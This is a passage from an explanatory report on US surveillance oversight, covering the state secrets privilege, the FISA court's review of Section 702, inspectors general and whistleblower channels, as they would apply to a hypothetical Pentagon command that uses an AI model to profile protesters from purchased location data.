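Critics object that plaintiffs need evidence of surveillance to stay in court, but the doctrine lets the government exclude that evidence because it would show whether the surveillance took place. Al-Haramain's lawyers had possessed the evidence and still could not use it. Private review by a judge does not always solve the problem. In Carolyn Jewel's case against the NSA, the trial judge read classified material alone and concluded in 2019 that he could not even announce whether she had standing without endangering national security.

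The government replies that revealing a secret can be dangerous even when the plaintiff has a good claim. Even a ruling on standing can reveal whether someone is under surveillance, as Justice Alito warned in *Clapper*. The government also argues that a trial without the secret evidence can be unfair to the defendant, because an agency with a good reason for watching someone might lose if it could not state that reason.

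A court may need to keep the answer secret for the reasons the government gives, but those reasons are not evidence that the government's answer is correct. Berzon noted that the government is a party to these cases and also holds the secrets. She did not accuse it of bad faith, but thought this conflict could lead even honest officials to claim too much.

The two sides also disagree about where the privilege comes from. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supported the *Fazaga* plaintiffs, argues that judges made it as part of the common law, which Congress can change. The government says it also rests on the president's constitutional powers, which would make it harder for Congress to limit. The Supreme Court left the question open in 2022.

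### The Justice Department's own checks

In September 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder issued a policy meant to prevent unnecessary claims of privilege. Under it, the Justice Department defends a claim only when disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm to national security. An agency may not use the privilege to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. It must explain the harm in detail, a committee of senior department officials reviews the request, and the attorney general normally has to approve it. If the claim is valid but the lawsuit credibly alleges wrongdoing, the department is supposed to refer the allegations to an inspector general.

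The department supplemented the policy in September 2022 and was still applying the updated version in October 2025, according to its *Fazaga* petition. But the executive branch is checking its own claims, and plaintiffs cannot enforce the policy. Holder approved the claim in *Fazaga* in 2011, and officials upheld it after reviews in 2022 and 2025, even though Berzon thought it "far from certain" that all the information still needed to be secret.

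The government has recently claimed the state secrets privilege in a variety of cases. In March 2025, it invoked the privilege to avoid giving a federal judge details of flights that had taken deported Venezuelans to El Salvador, although flight-tracking websites had already published some of them. It also used the privilege to withhold information about its efforts to bring back Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had mistakenly deported there. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes a case closer to the AI industry, in which the government defeated a lawsuit accusing it of infringing a patent and copyright on object-identification software.

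### What the teacher would face

The printed page might not help the teacher for long. The Pentagon would probably refuse to say whether it was genuine and claim the privilege over the original. A judge could follow *Al-Haramain* and exclude the page, and *Zubaydah* suggests that publication alone would not end the secrecy. The ACLU could rely on the leaked Verizon order, though, because the government had admitted that the phone records program existed.

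If her evidence survived, the Pentagon could still raise a secret defence, such as a threat to the base. Her chances might depend on where she sued. The D.C. Circuit dismisses a case over a secret defence only if that defence would succeed, so a judge there would probably have to read about the threat. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, where the Pentagon is, dismissed Wikimedia's case without finding that the NSA's defence was true.

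Section 1806(f) would not help her, because FISA does not cover purchased location records. She also could not expect much money, because sovereign immunity can defeat a claim against the government, as it did in *Al-Haramain*, and recent Supreme Court decisions all but rule out damages from individual officials in national security cases. The limits on damages matter less to her than they did to Al-Haramain's lawyers, because she mainly wants the command to delete her file, and Congress has generally allowed people to seek court orders of that kind against agencies.

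Her most promising claim is probably that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to trace protesters' phones to their homes, even with purchased data. A court could decide much of that claim from the law and a few basic facts. But the Pentagon could still bring the threat to the base back into the case by arguing that it made a warrantless search reasonable.

### What official confirmation would change

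An official statement about military AI could remove some of these obstacles, depending on how much it confirmed.

| What the Pentagon confirms | What changes for the teacher |
|---|---|
| The military has AI models on classified networks, as it announced in May 2026 | Very little |
| This command uses a model to analyse purchased location data | The practice is no longer secret, but she still has to show that it included her |
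| The command profiled every American it could identify at the protest | She can probably establish standing by proving that she was there with her phone, though the command's reasons may still be secret |
| Her page is genuine | She can probably use it as evidence, though the reasons may still be secret |

The Bush administration's statements about warrantless wiretapping allowed Al-Haramain's lawsuit to continue, but they did not show that the NSA had listened to anyone in particular. A program that covers everyone in a group is different because members can know they are covered without seeing a secret list.

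Confirmation that the command had used a model would also help the teacher challenge the practice itself, not just her own file. Labour unions have already sued over a program that, according to EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), uses AI to monitor the speech of noncitizens who are lawfully in the country. Officials have spoken publicly about revoking visas over such speech, so the unions have more evidence than the teacher does.

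The Pentagon has little reason to confirm anything that would help her, but agencies sometimes disclose a secret for their own reasons. In 2009, the FBI revealed during an unrelated prosecution that Monteilh was an informant. Fifteen years later, that disclosure was one of Berzon's reasons for letting the lawsuit continue.

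## What can the secret surveillance court catch?

Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) routinely read Top Secret evidence, and they do not need a plaintiff who can prove she was watched. They can therefore examine surveillance that the teacher could never get an ordinary judge to review. But the court learns of most violations from the government. It also supervises only what FISA covers, so it would have no authority over the protesters' profiles.

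### Warrants and yearly rules

The chief justice picks eleven federal district judges to serve on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). Its original job resembles issuing warrants. To wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the United States, an official needs the attorney general's approval and must submit a sworn application, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The application describes the target, gives the facts behind the suspicion and proposes rules to limit what the government keeps about Americans. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause, with nobody arguing for the target.

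Under Section 702, the judge reviews the rules for surveillance, not individual targets. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications that describe the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. They attach rules on whom the agencies may target, how long they may keep information about Americans, and how analysts may search it. The judge checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and considers whether the agencies have been following them. If the rules fall short, the government must fix them within 30 days or stop.

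In 2015 Congress added outside advisers to the court. The court must generally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. These advisers have security clearances and can argue against the government, but they do not represent the people under surveillance.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes a case in which the advisers took part. The government sought to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, which Congress had added to the definition of foreign intelligence in 2024. In February 2025 the judge held that the proposed rules violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Under those rules, a target did not need any link to a foreign power, so the government was likely to pick up many messages about Americans and ordinary crime. The judge found this defect in the written rules, without waiting for someone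 to break them. The court approved the program that April, according to ODNI (2025).

Critics often call the court a rubber stamp because it approves nearly everything. Its presiding judge responded in 2013 that about 24% of the government's submissions over three months had changed substantially during the court's review. That is a fair reply about the applications the court sees, but the figure doesn't cover surveillance the government can conduct without applying.

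### Where the protesters' profiles fall

| Activity | What the FISC reviews |
|---|---|
| Wiretapping a suspected foreign agent in the United States | Each application |
| Collecting foreigners' messages from US companies under Section 702 | The yearly rules and reported violations |
| Searching raw Section 702 data for an American's messages | The search rules and reported violations |
| Collecting foreigners' messages abroad under Executive Order 12333 | Nothing |
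| Buying location records from a broker | Nothing |
| Running an AI model on records the government bought or collected outside FISA | Nothing |

The analyst's work falls in the last two rows, so no official had to ask the court for anything. Other agencies buy location records too. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) told colleagues in an April letter that FBI Director Kash Patel has publicly confirmed that the bureau buys them.

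The court would have a role if the analyst also wanted the protesters' emails. Only the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center may hold raw Section 702 data, so the analyst would need a colleague at one of them to run the search. The search would generally need to be likely to find foreign intelligence, and the colleague would have to record any American's name used as a search term. A search for an ordinary protester would probably fail that test, and the Justice Department might report the violation to the court. The court could learn about an improper search for one protester's emails this way, but it would never learn about profiles of several thousand people.

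### The secret meaning of "relevant"

Even where the court has authority, it can weaken a compliance-based clause by approving an interpretation of the law that nobody outside the government knows about. The best example is Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. Most readers would have assumed that the records had to be connected to a suspect.

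In May 2006 the FISC accepted a very different reading, under which the records of practically every call in the country were relevant. The government argued that terrorists' calls were scattered among everyone else's, and that the NSA could find them only by searching a complete set of records. The court ordered phone companies to hand over the records and renewed the orders roughly every 90 days. It did not publish a full explanation of its reasoning until 2013, after a leak had exposed the program.

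The government's argument had some basis in ordinary law, since courts let investigators demand large sets of records even when only a few will be useful. But those demands are normally limited to a particular company, person or period. The government had relied on its concept of relevance for nine years when the Second Circuit, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, called it "unprecedented and unwarranted".

In 2010, lawyers for an AI company with an "all lawful purposes" contract could have read Section 215 without discovering how the court interpreted it. Because a judge had endorsed that interpretation, the company would have found it harder to challenge than a secret opinion from Justice Department lawyers.

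A similar problem may exist today. Wyden says several administrations have relied on a secret interpretation related to Section 702 that directly affects Americans' privacy. He described it in a classified letter that only members of Congress and cleared staff can read. OpenAI's contract cites FISA as a limit on what the Pentagon may do, but OpenAI cannot know whether that limit means what it appears to mean unless it has learned of the interpretation some other way.

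### Violations the government reports on itself

The FISC has no investigators who inspect the agencies' computers, so it depends on the Justice Department and the agencies to find and report violations. They report many, and the judges have sometimes reacted strongly.

The NSA's phone records program is an early example. The court allowed the NSA to search the records only with numbers it had reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the NSA had been automatically comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the safeguard "has never functioned effectively". For several months he made the NSA ask the court's permission before searching for a number, except in emergencies.

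In 2011 the government told the court that the NSA's collection from internet cables sometimes picked up bundles of several messages travelling together, which Lawfare calls "multiple communication transactions". If one message in a bundle concerned a target, the NSA got the whole bundle. Judge John Bates found that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of wholly domestic messages a year. In October he ruled that its handling of the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had revealed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. The NSA tightened its rules, and the court approved them the next month.

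Later rulings concerned the FBI's searches for Americans' messages. In October 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) held that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In March 2017 alone, the FBI ran more than 70,000 searches connected with security checks on people who needed access to its buildings, according to the encyclopaedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The judge agreed with outside advisers that FBI staff should have to write down their reasons for looking at Americans' messages.

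The same article also reports more than 278,000 improper searches and says the problem was worst in late 2020 and early 2021. An opinion from April 2022 describes searches for 133 people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The court still approved Section 702 for another year because it thought the FBI's new safeguards deserved a chance to work.

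| Violation | When it was happening | When the court ruled | When the public could read the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA checks phone records against unapproved numbers | From 2006 | March 2009 | September 2013 |
| The NSA collects wholly domestic messages | By 2008 | October 2011 | August 2013 |
| The FBI runs tens of thousands of improper searches | By 2017 | October 2018 | October 2019 |
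| The FBI searches for protesters and campaign donors | By 2020 | April 2022 | May 2023 |
| An FBI filter bypasses the search rules | By 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| The FBI, NSA and CIA use similar filters | Not public | March 2026 | Still secret in early December 2026 |

A company that relied on published rulings to check the government's compliance would therefore learn of a violation years after it started. Those rulings also cover only violations that somebody noticed. A coding error in November 2020 stopped an FBI system from deleting old emails and chats. The bureau wrongly kept about 72 million items, and its staff opened 130,514 of them after their deletion dates. Technical problems can also delay the NSA's reporting. After the agency changed its compliance software in August 2024, late notices about targets who turned out to be American or in the United States rose from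 63 in three months to 889 in the next three.

Supporters of Section 702 argue that the system has improved. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that since Congress added 56 reforms in 2024 "we have seen zero evidence of intentional abuse", as quoted in Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To ‘KILL FISA’* (2026). Official figures partly support him. The FBI searched for Americans using 119,383 terms in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Reviewers found that 171 of 19,364 FBI searches (0.9%) in the sample before the court in March 2025 broke the main rule, compared with 4.2% in a sample the court discussed a year earlier.

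These figures are seriously incomplete because the FBI also ran searches that it did not count. Goitein (2026), a critic of Section 702 at the Brennan Center for Justice, told a Senate committee that nobody had tracked or audited those searches. The number of searches and the violation rate could both be higher than reported. The fall is so large that the reforms probably did reduce careless searching, but nobody can say by how much.

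### What counts as a search when software does the searching?

The uncounted searches came from a tool called a participants filter. An FBI employee looking at a target's messages could open a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, pick a name and read that person's messages. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that picking a name was a new search, not a way of sorting results, so the legal requirements applied. The department could not check whether past uses had complied because it did not have the records. The FBI switched the tool off.

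Other tools raised the same issue a year later. On 17 March 2026 a FISC judge renewed Section 702 for another year but objected to filters that the FBI, NSA and other agencies used on raw data, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The opinion is secret. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, says the FBI had continued to use a similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The American Prospect (2026) reported, based on talking points the administration sent to Congress, that the judge required the agencies to "re-engineer" the tools. Wyden wrote in April that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal.

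The March 2025 opinion also describes an NSA system that automatically searched Section 702 data using phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers the agency had chosen under Executive Order 12333. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so a search that was proper under the order might be improper under the statute. The government argued that its internal policies prevented improper searches and that suspending the system would "significantly degrade" the NSA's reporting. The judge was not convinced and demanded more information, but approved the program.

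Language models could make it much harder to say what counts as a search. FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve Americans' communications. Suppose an NSA analyst uses a model to summarise what a foreign target's contacts have said about a coming protest. The analyst has not named any American, but the model may process the messages of dozens of Americans. Just Security notes that models can combine thousands of documents and interpret slang or indirect references, which makes Americans' messages already in the NSA's database more revealing.

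The rulings on filters suggest that the court would consider what the model retrieved as well as what the analyst typed. That would be sensible, because people lose the same privacy when a model reads their messages whether or not somebody typed their names. But it would be difficult to apply, because counting every message a model reads as a search could turn one question into thousands of searches that each need a justification, while counting none would let the analyst learn about Americans without leaving any trace in the official statistics.

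*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, argues that one change in the Section 702 procedures probably concerns AI. It proposes that the legality of an automated step should depend first on whether a human can observe the result. This would let computers sort data without triggering the rules each time. The test is less helpful if a model reads everything and shows the analyst only a conclusion. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of a model that assigns every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. An analyst who saw a score would learn something drawn from all the messages without seeing any of them.

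### Can an AI company go to the court?

Companies that receive surveillance orders may challenge them. In 2007 the government served directives on Yahoo under the Protect America Act, a temporary predecessor to Section 702. Yahoo refused to comply because it thought the surveillance violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The FISC ruled against it in April 2008, and the government sought a fine of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo then complied but appealed, and the FISC's court of review ruled against it that August.

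In Yahoo's case, the court of review let the company argue for its customers' rights because the law expressly allowed anyone who received a directive to challenge it. An AI company suing over a contract normally cannot argue for other people's rights. Yahoo's customers did not learn that it had fought for them until 2013, when its role in the case became public.

Another company won by arguing that it did not fit the legal definition of a communications provider. The FISC agreed in 2022, and the court of review upheld the ruling in 2023. Press reports said the company ran a data centre. Congress responded in 2024 by widening the definition to cover almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Wyden calls this the "make anyone a spy" provision and says it could apply to people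 who repair cables or Wi-Fi routers. President Joe Biden's administration promised to use it only in narrow circumstances, but the promise did not bind its successor.

The wider definition could easily cover OpenAI, whose servers store ChatGPT conversations from users around the world. A directive might require the company to hand over a foreign target's chats, and OpenAI could object, as Yahoo did. But a company receives no directive when it supplies analysis software, so OpenAI would still have none to challenge over the protesters' profiles.

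Under FISA, OpenAI could instead ask the FISC for permission to file a brief as an outside adviser. The court may also appoint technical experts, who could explain how a language model searches a database. That might be valuable in a case about AI and Section 702, but OpenAI would have to know that the case existed, and the court still could not rule on purchased records.

Wyden doubts that the largest technology companies would object even when they had the chance. He points out that they are trying to win favour with the administration and the public cannot see whether they resisted an order. Yahoo's resistance shows that companies sometimes do more than the law requires, but Yahoo faced a threat of fines and got no public credit for years.

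### Getting the court's opinions published

If outsiders could read the court's opinions promptly, a company could at least check what the government's lawyers meant by "lawful". In 2016 the ACLU asked the FISC to release its significant opinions from September 2001 to June 2015, arguing that the First Amendment gives the public a right to see them. In 2020 both the FISC and its court of review said they had no jurisdiction over the request. The ACLU asked the Supreme Court to intervene in *ACLU v. United States*, and the government argued that the justices had no jurisdiction either.

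The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, writing, "If these matters are not worthy of our time, what is?" The government's best argument was that Congress had already set up a system in which intelligence officials review opinions for release, and that judges are badly placed to decide what would help a foreign spy. That system lets the executive branch decide whether to publish opinions that may criticise it.

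Congress now requires the government to finish its review of important opinions within 180 days. The March 2025 opinion came out just inside that period, on 12 September 2025 (ODNI, 2025). The government did not release the March 2026 opinion. In April, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and its senior Democrat had asked for its release within 15 days so that senators could read it before voting on Section 702, according to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office. Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that the administration had refused, and wrote that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights.

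The legal deadline passed on 13 September. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November and asked which officials were responsible, according to VPNLab's *Senators* (2026). Laperruque argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) that the administration is breaking the law to conceal its misconduct. Officials may have good reasons to black out parts of the opinion, such as details of how a filter works, but those reasons would not justify withholding all of it, since the government published a redacted account of the FBI's earlier filter.

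### What changed when Section 702 lapsed

Congress had set Section 702 to expire in April 2026 and could not agree on a full renewal. After a short extension, the House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew it for three years. The bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to explain in writing its searches for information about Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill did not become law, and the next day both chambers agreed to extend the program only until 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

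Democratic support then collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The last attempt at another extension failed, and Section 702 lapsed.

The lapse changed little at first. The FISC's March order allows collection to continue until 17 March 2027, and the court keeps its authority over it. Companies must still obey existing directives. The FISC had decided the same thing in 2008, when the Protect America Act expired during Yahoo's case.

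The change would be much larger after March, when the government would generally need a separate order for each foreigner whose messages it wanted to collect from a US company. For each order, it would have to show probable cause that the person was a foreign power or its agent, which it could not realistically do for roughly 350,000 targets. The lapse also repealed the neighbouring sections of FISA, which had required a court order before the government targeted an American abroad.

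Members of both parties want to restore Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January, perhaps by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Baratta reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) that Himes expects "a very different 702" to emerge if they wait. Privacy groups want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Congress had not settled the question by 18 November. A warrant rule limited to Section 702 data would not protect the protesters, because the analyst never used that data.

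If Congress does nothing, the FISC might supervise less surveillance. In June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could not lawfully replace every power that Section 702 gave, particularly the power to compel US companies to help. But the court would no longer supervise any collection that moved from Section 702 to an executive order, and a contract for "all lawful purposes" would still allow the Pentagon to run an AI model on the results.

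## What can inspectors general and Congress catch?

The Pentagon's inspector general (IG) could review the protesters' profiles, although the FISC could not. Investigators with clearances can demand files from a military command without needing an injured plaintiff, and congressional committees can ask for the same files. But neither an IG nor a committee can order the command to delete a profile, and both usually need someone to tell them where to look.

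### Who could open the file

| Office | What it oversees | Could it examine the profiles? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon IG | The whole department, including military commands | Yes |
| NSA IG | The National Security Agency | Only if NSA staff or data played a part |
| Intelligence community IG | Programs under the director of national intelligence | Only if an intelligence agency took part |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Federal programs and spending | Yes, though it usually studies programs, not single incidents |

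The Pentagon's inspector general (DoW OIG) would be the natural investigator. The office's *About the DoW Office of Inspector General* describes "broad access to Department programs" and a power to subpoena documents and testimony. A federal court can enforce those subpoenas under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*. The IG must question federal employees by other means, but it could subpoena OpenAI's engineer and the prime contractor's administrator. A company afraid of looking disloyal might welcome a subpoena, because it would then have to answer.

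An IG's investigation ends in findings and recommendations. The IG can refer a suspected crime to prosecutors, but it cannot compensate a protester, enforce OpenAI's contract or order the command to stop. The IG could report a breach of the March ban, but OpenAI might never see the report if it was classified.

### The secretary's power to stop an inquiry

Most inspectors general (IGs) work under only the general supervision of their agency's head. But the Pentagon IG comes under the defense secretary's "authority, direction, and control" when an audit or investigation needs information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans or certain other secrets. The secretary may stop the IG from starting or finishing such an inquiry, seeing the information or issuing a subpoena after deciding that this is necessary to preserve national security.

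This power would almost certainly cover the profiles. Even if the analyst's work were called base security, the secretary could still use it, because the list also covers anything whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

If the secretary blocks an inquiry, the IG must tell several congressional committees within 30 days. The secretary then has another 30 days to give the committees reasons. A sensible argument for this power is that an auditor's questions could reveal a planned attack to people who do not need to know about it. The notice to Congress also discourages the secretary from using the power. But the decision still rests with an official whose own policy may have caused the problem.

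Hegseth did not stop an inquiry into his own conduct. In spring 2025 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the IG's office to examine his use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview, and in December the office, then under an acting head, concluded that he had broken department policy and put the operation at risk. The case shows that the office can criticise the secretary, but the public already knew about the messages because a magazine had published them, whereas a secretary could block an inquiry into secret profiles without the public noticing.

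### What earlier inquiries found

The most relevant inquiry concerned the warrantless surveillance that President Bush authorised in October 2001. In 2008, Congress ordered five IGs to review it, and they published an unclassified report in July 2009, almost eight years after the program began. The Justice Department's IG called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the department had relied on a single lawyer, John Yoo, for the first legal assessment. The NSA's IG did not learn of the program until August 2002. Five former officials, including Yoo and former attorney general John Ashcroft, refused to be interviewed, and the IGs could not compel them. In October 2009, Congress gave the Pentagon IG the power to subpoena witnesses.

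The Justice Department's IG worked faster on national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand phone, bank and other records without a judge's approval. Congress ordered a review in 2006, and the first report came out in March 2007. Investigators checked 77 case files and found that 17 contained violations the FBI had not reported. They also found more than 700 letters that asked phone companies for records by citing emergencies, often when there was none. The FBI stopped sending these emergency letters.

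A further report in 2010 described how three phone companies had placed employees inside an FBI office. Agents sometimes asked them for records by email, in conversation or on sticky notes, without any legal paperwork. These employees were in a position somewhat like that of OpenAI's cleared engineers, and sitting beside the agents seems to have made them more willing to help. An outside auditor with access to the files and instructions from Congress to look uncovered the practice.

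The NSA's IG has also found staff who misused surveillance for personal reasons. In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the IG listed 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. One employee searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system. Another listened to foreign women's calls for about five years before one of them, who worked for the US government, grew suspicious. Several cases emerged because the employee confessed, sometimes when facing a polygraph test. Relying on confessions would not catch the analyst, who had a lawyer's approval and would have nothing to confess.

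### Recent reviews of military AI

Inspectors general have begun to examine military AI, but mostly how it is managed. In November 2024 the Pentagon IG found that delays in issuing basic policies had left the responsibilities of the department's chief AI office unclear, according to a DoD OIG press release. NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists an audit of how the NSA had integrated AI and notes that the agency accepted the recommendations. The Pentagon and NSA inspectors general also announced a joint evaluation of the use of AI in intercepting communications, Defense Daily reported.

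The review closest to the analyst's case concerned Palantir's Maven platform. DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026) contains one recommendation, which is secret, like the rest of the report. The office listed the report in February with no redacted version available. If the investigators found a breach of a vendor's terms, the vendor could not learn that from the public listing. On 29 June the office opened its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) to check what the Pentagon had done about this report and four earlier ones.

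GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined whether the Pentagon, which reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, was following its own principles for "responsible AI". Officials acknowledged that projects did not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

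GAO also described a change in what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI," which now includes the demand in Hegseth's January strategy for models free of vendors' usage limits. An auditor applying that standard could count a use restriction as a fault. Since August 2025, the chief AI office has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic.

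### Dismissals and new rules for complaints

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. They included all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general, and each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither.

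Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate them because she did not consider losing 30 days in the job irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). A president can therefore still remove an IG by giving proper notice, and may not be ordered to reinstate one removed without it. The Senate confirmed Storch's successor, Platte Moring, in December 2025 (DoW OIG, 2026), after the office had gone almost a year without a confirmed head.

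Hegseth changed how the military handles complaints in a batch of memos on 30 September 2025. He told generals that the IG process had been "weaponized" and had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat", according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025). The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announced Memorandums* (2025) told the military services, as far as the law permits, to:

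- decide within seven duty days whether a complaint is credible, then investigate or close it
- treat a complaint as not credible if it arrives more than a year after the event, unless it offers compelling new evidence
- send the subject of a complaint an update every 14 days, including the next steps
- track people who repeatedly file complaints that lack credible evidence

Some of this could help people under investigation, whose careers can stall during a long wait for an answer. Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought the credibility check and the updates might help but objected to the focus on repeat complainants, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025). House Oversight Democrats (2025) argued that the deadline conflicts with existing procedures and that regular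 updates could help a suspect destroy evidence or retaliate.

They also accused Hegseth of trying to end anonymous whistleblowing, but the memo they cited replaces anonymous reports with confidential ones only in the military's equal opportunity program.

The rules are poorly suited to classified surveillance. Seven duty days may not be enough time to get an investigator access to a restricted network and find out where the phone records came from. A one-year limit matters more when the people affected do not know anything has happened. Another memo in the batch removed Privacy Act training from the list of common military courses. That act generally forbids agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. It may be the law most plainly relevant to the profiles, and fewer people at the command will now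 have learned about it.

### The oversight board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats, reviews and advises on counterterrorism programs. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's phone records program lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Its members hold clearances and publish much of what they find, so its reports have often been the best description outsiders have of how a secret program works.

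In January 2025 the White House removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one Republican, two short of the number needed to open new inquiries. Two of the three sued, and Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone searches in 2009, ruled for them in May 2025. The statute doesn't expressly limit the president's power to remove members, but Walton inferred a limit from the independence Congress had given the board. The D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling that July, which kept both members off the board while the government appealed.

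### Where an engineer could take a concern

An OpenAI engineer who came across the profiles could lawfully describe them to the Pentagon inspector general through a secure channel. The engineer could also follow security procedures to approach the congressional intelligence or armed services committees.

People who work for intelligence agencies, including contractors' staff, have a special procedure for an "urgent concern". This means a serious problem or violation of law in an intelligence activity, as opposed to a disagreement about policy. It works as follows:

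1. The employee reports the concern to the IG.
2. The IG has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and pass it to the head of the agency or the director of national intelligence.
3. That official has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the IG does not find it credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first give notice and obtain the director's instructions on security.

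The engineer might not qualify, because the command is not an intelligence agency and could deny that the profiles were an intelligence activity. The engineer would then use the Pentagon IG's ordinary hotline, and the IG would have no matching duty to send the complaint to Congress.

The Inspector General Act forbids reprisals against federal employees and service members who go to an inspector general, but it does not mention contractors' staff, who have to rely on other laws.

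| Law | What it protects | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Defence contractors' and subcontractors' staff who report lawbreaking, gross waste or abuse of authority connected with a contract | It excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities by those agencies' contractors, and does not name OTs |
| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Intelligence agencies' staff and contractors who report to an IG, senior officials or the intelligence committees | The executive branch enforces it, and the employee cannot sue under it |
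| 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Anyone whose clearance an agency revokes in reprisal for a lawful report | Appeals stay inside the executive branch |

The first law is the strongest. It bars the company from punishing the engineer, even if a Pentagon official asks it to, and the engineer can eventually take the case to a jury. But if OpenAI's agreement is an OT, the company could argue that the law does not apply. The engineer would probably worry more about losing their security clearance, which OpenAI could not prevent.

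None of these laws protects someone who gives classified details to a reporter or a protester. Ryan Sweazey, a former Air Force inspector general who now campaigns for reform, told The War Horse that even complainants who use the approved route are turned away in 97.6% of cases.

### A complaint that took eight months to reach Congress

In spring 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that, for political reasons, officials had restricted a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The dispute that followed concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) cites news accounts that the underlying intelligence came from a phone call the NSA had intercepted.

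The chronology comes mainly from the employee's lawyers, in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), which quotes from the intelligence community inspector general's letter to Congress.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | The employee completes the complaint |
| 4 June | The acting IG, Tamara Johnson, finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot tell whether they are credible |
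| 6 June | The employee asks for instructions on how to contact Congress |
| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible and still cannot assess the second. Nobody tells the employee |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | The IG's office asks Gabbard's office for the instructions at least once a month |
| 2 February 2026 | The IG shows the complaint to eight congressional leaders, who may read it but not take notes |

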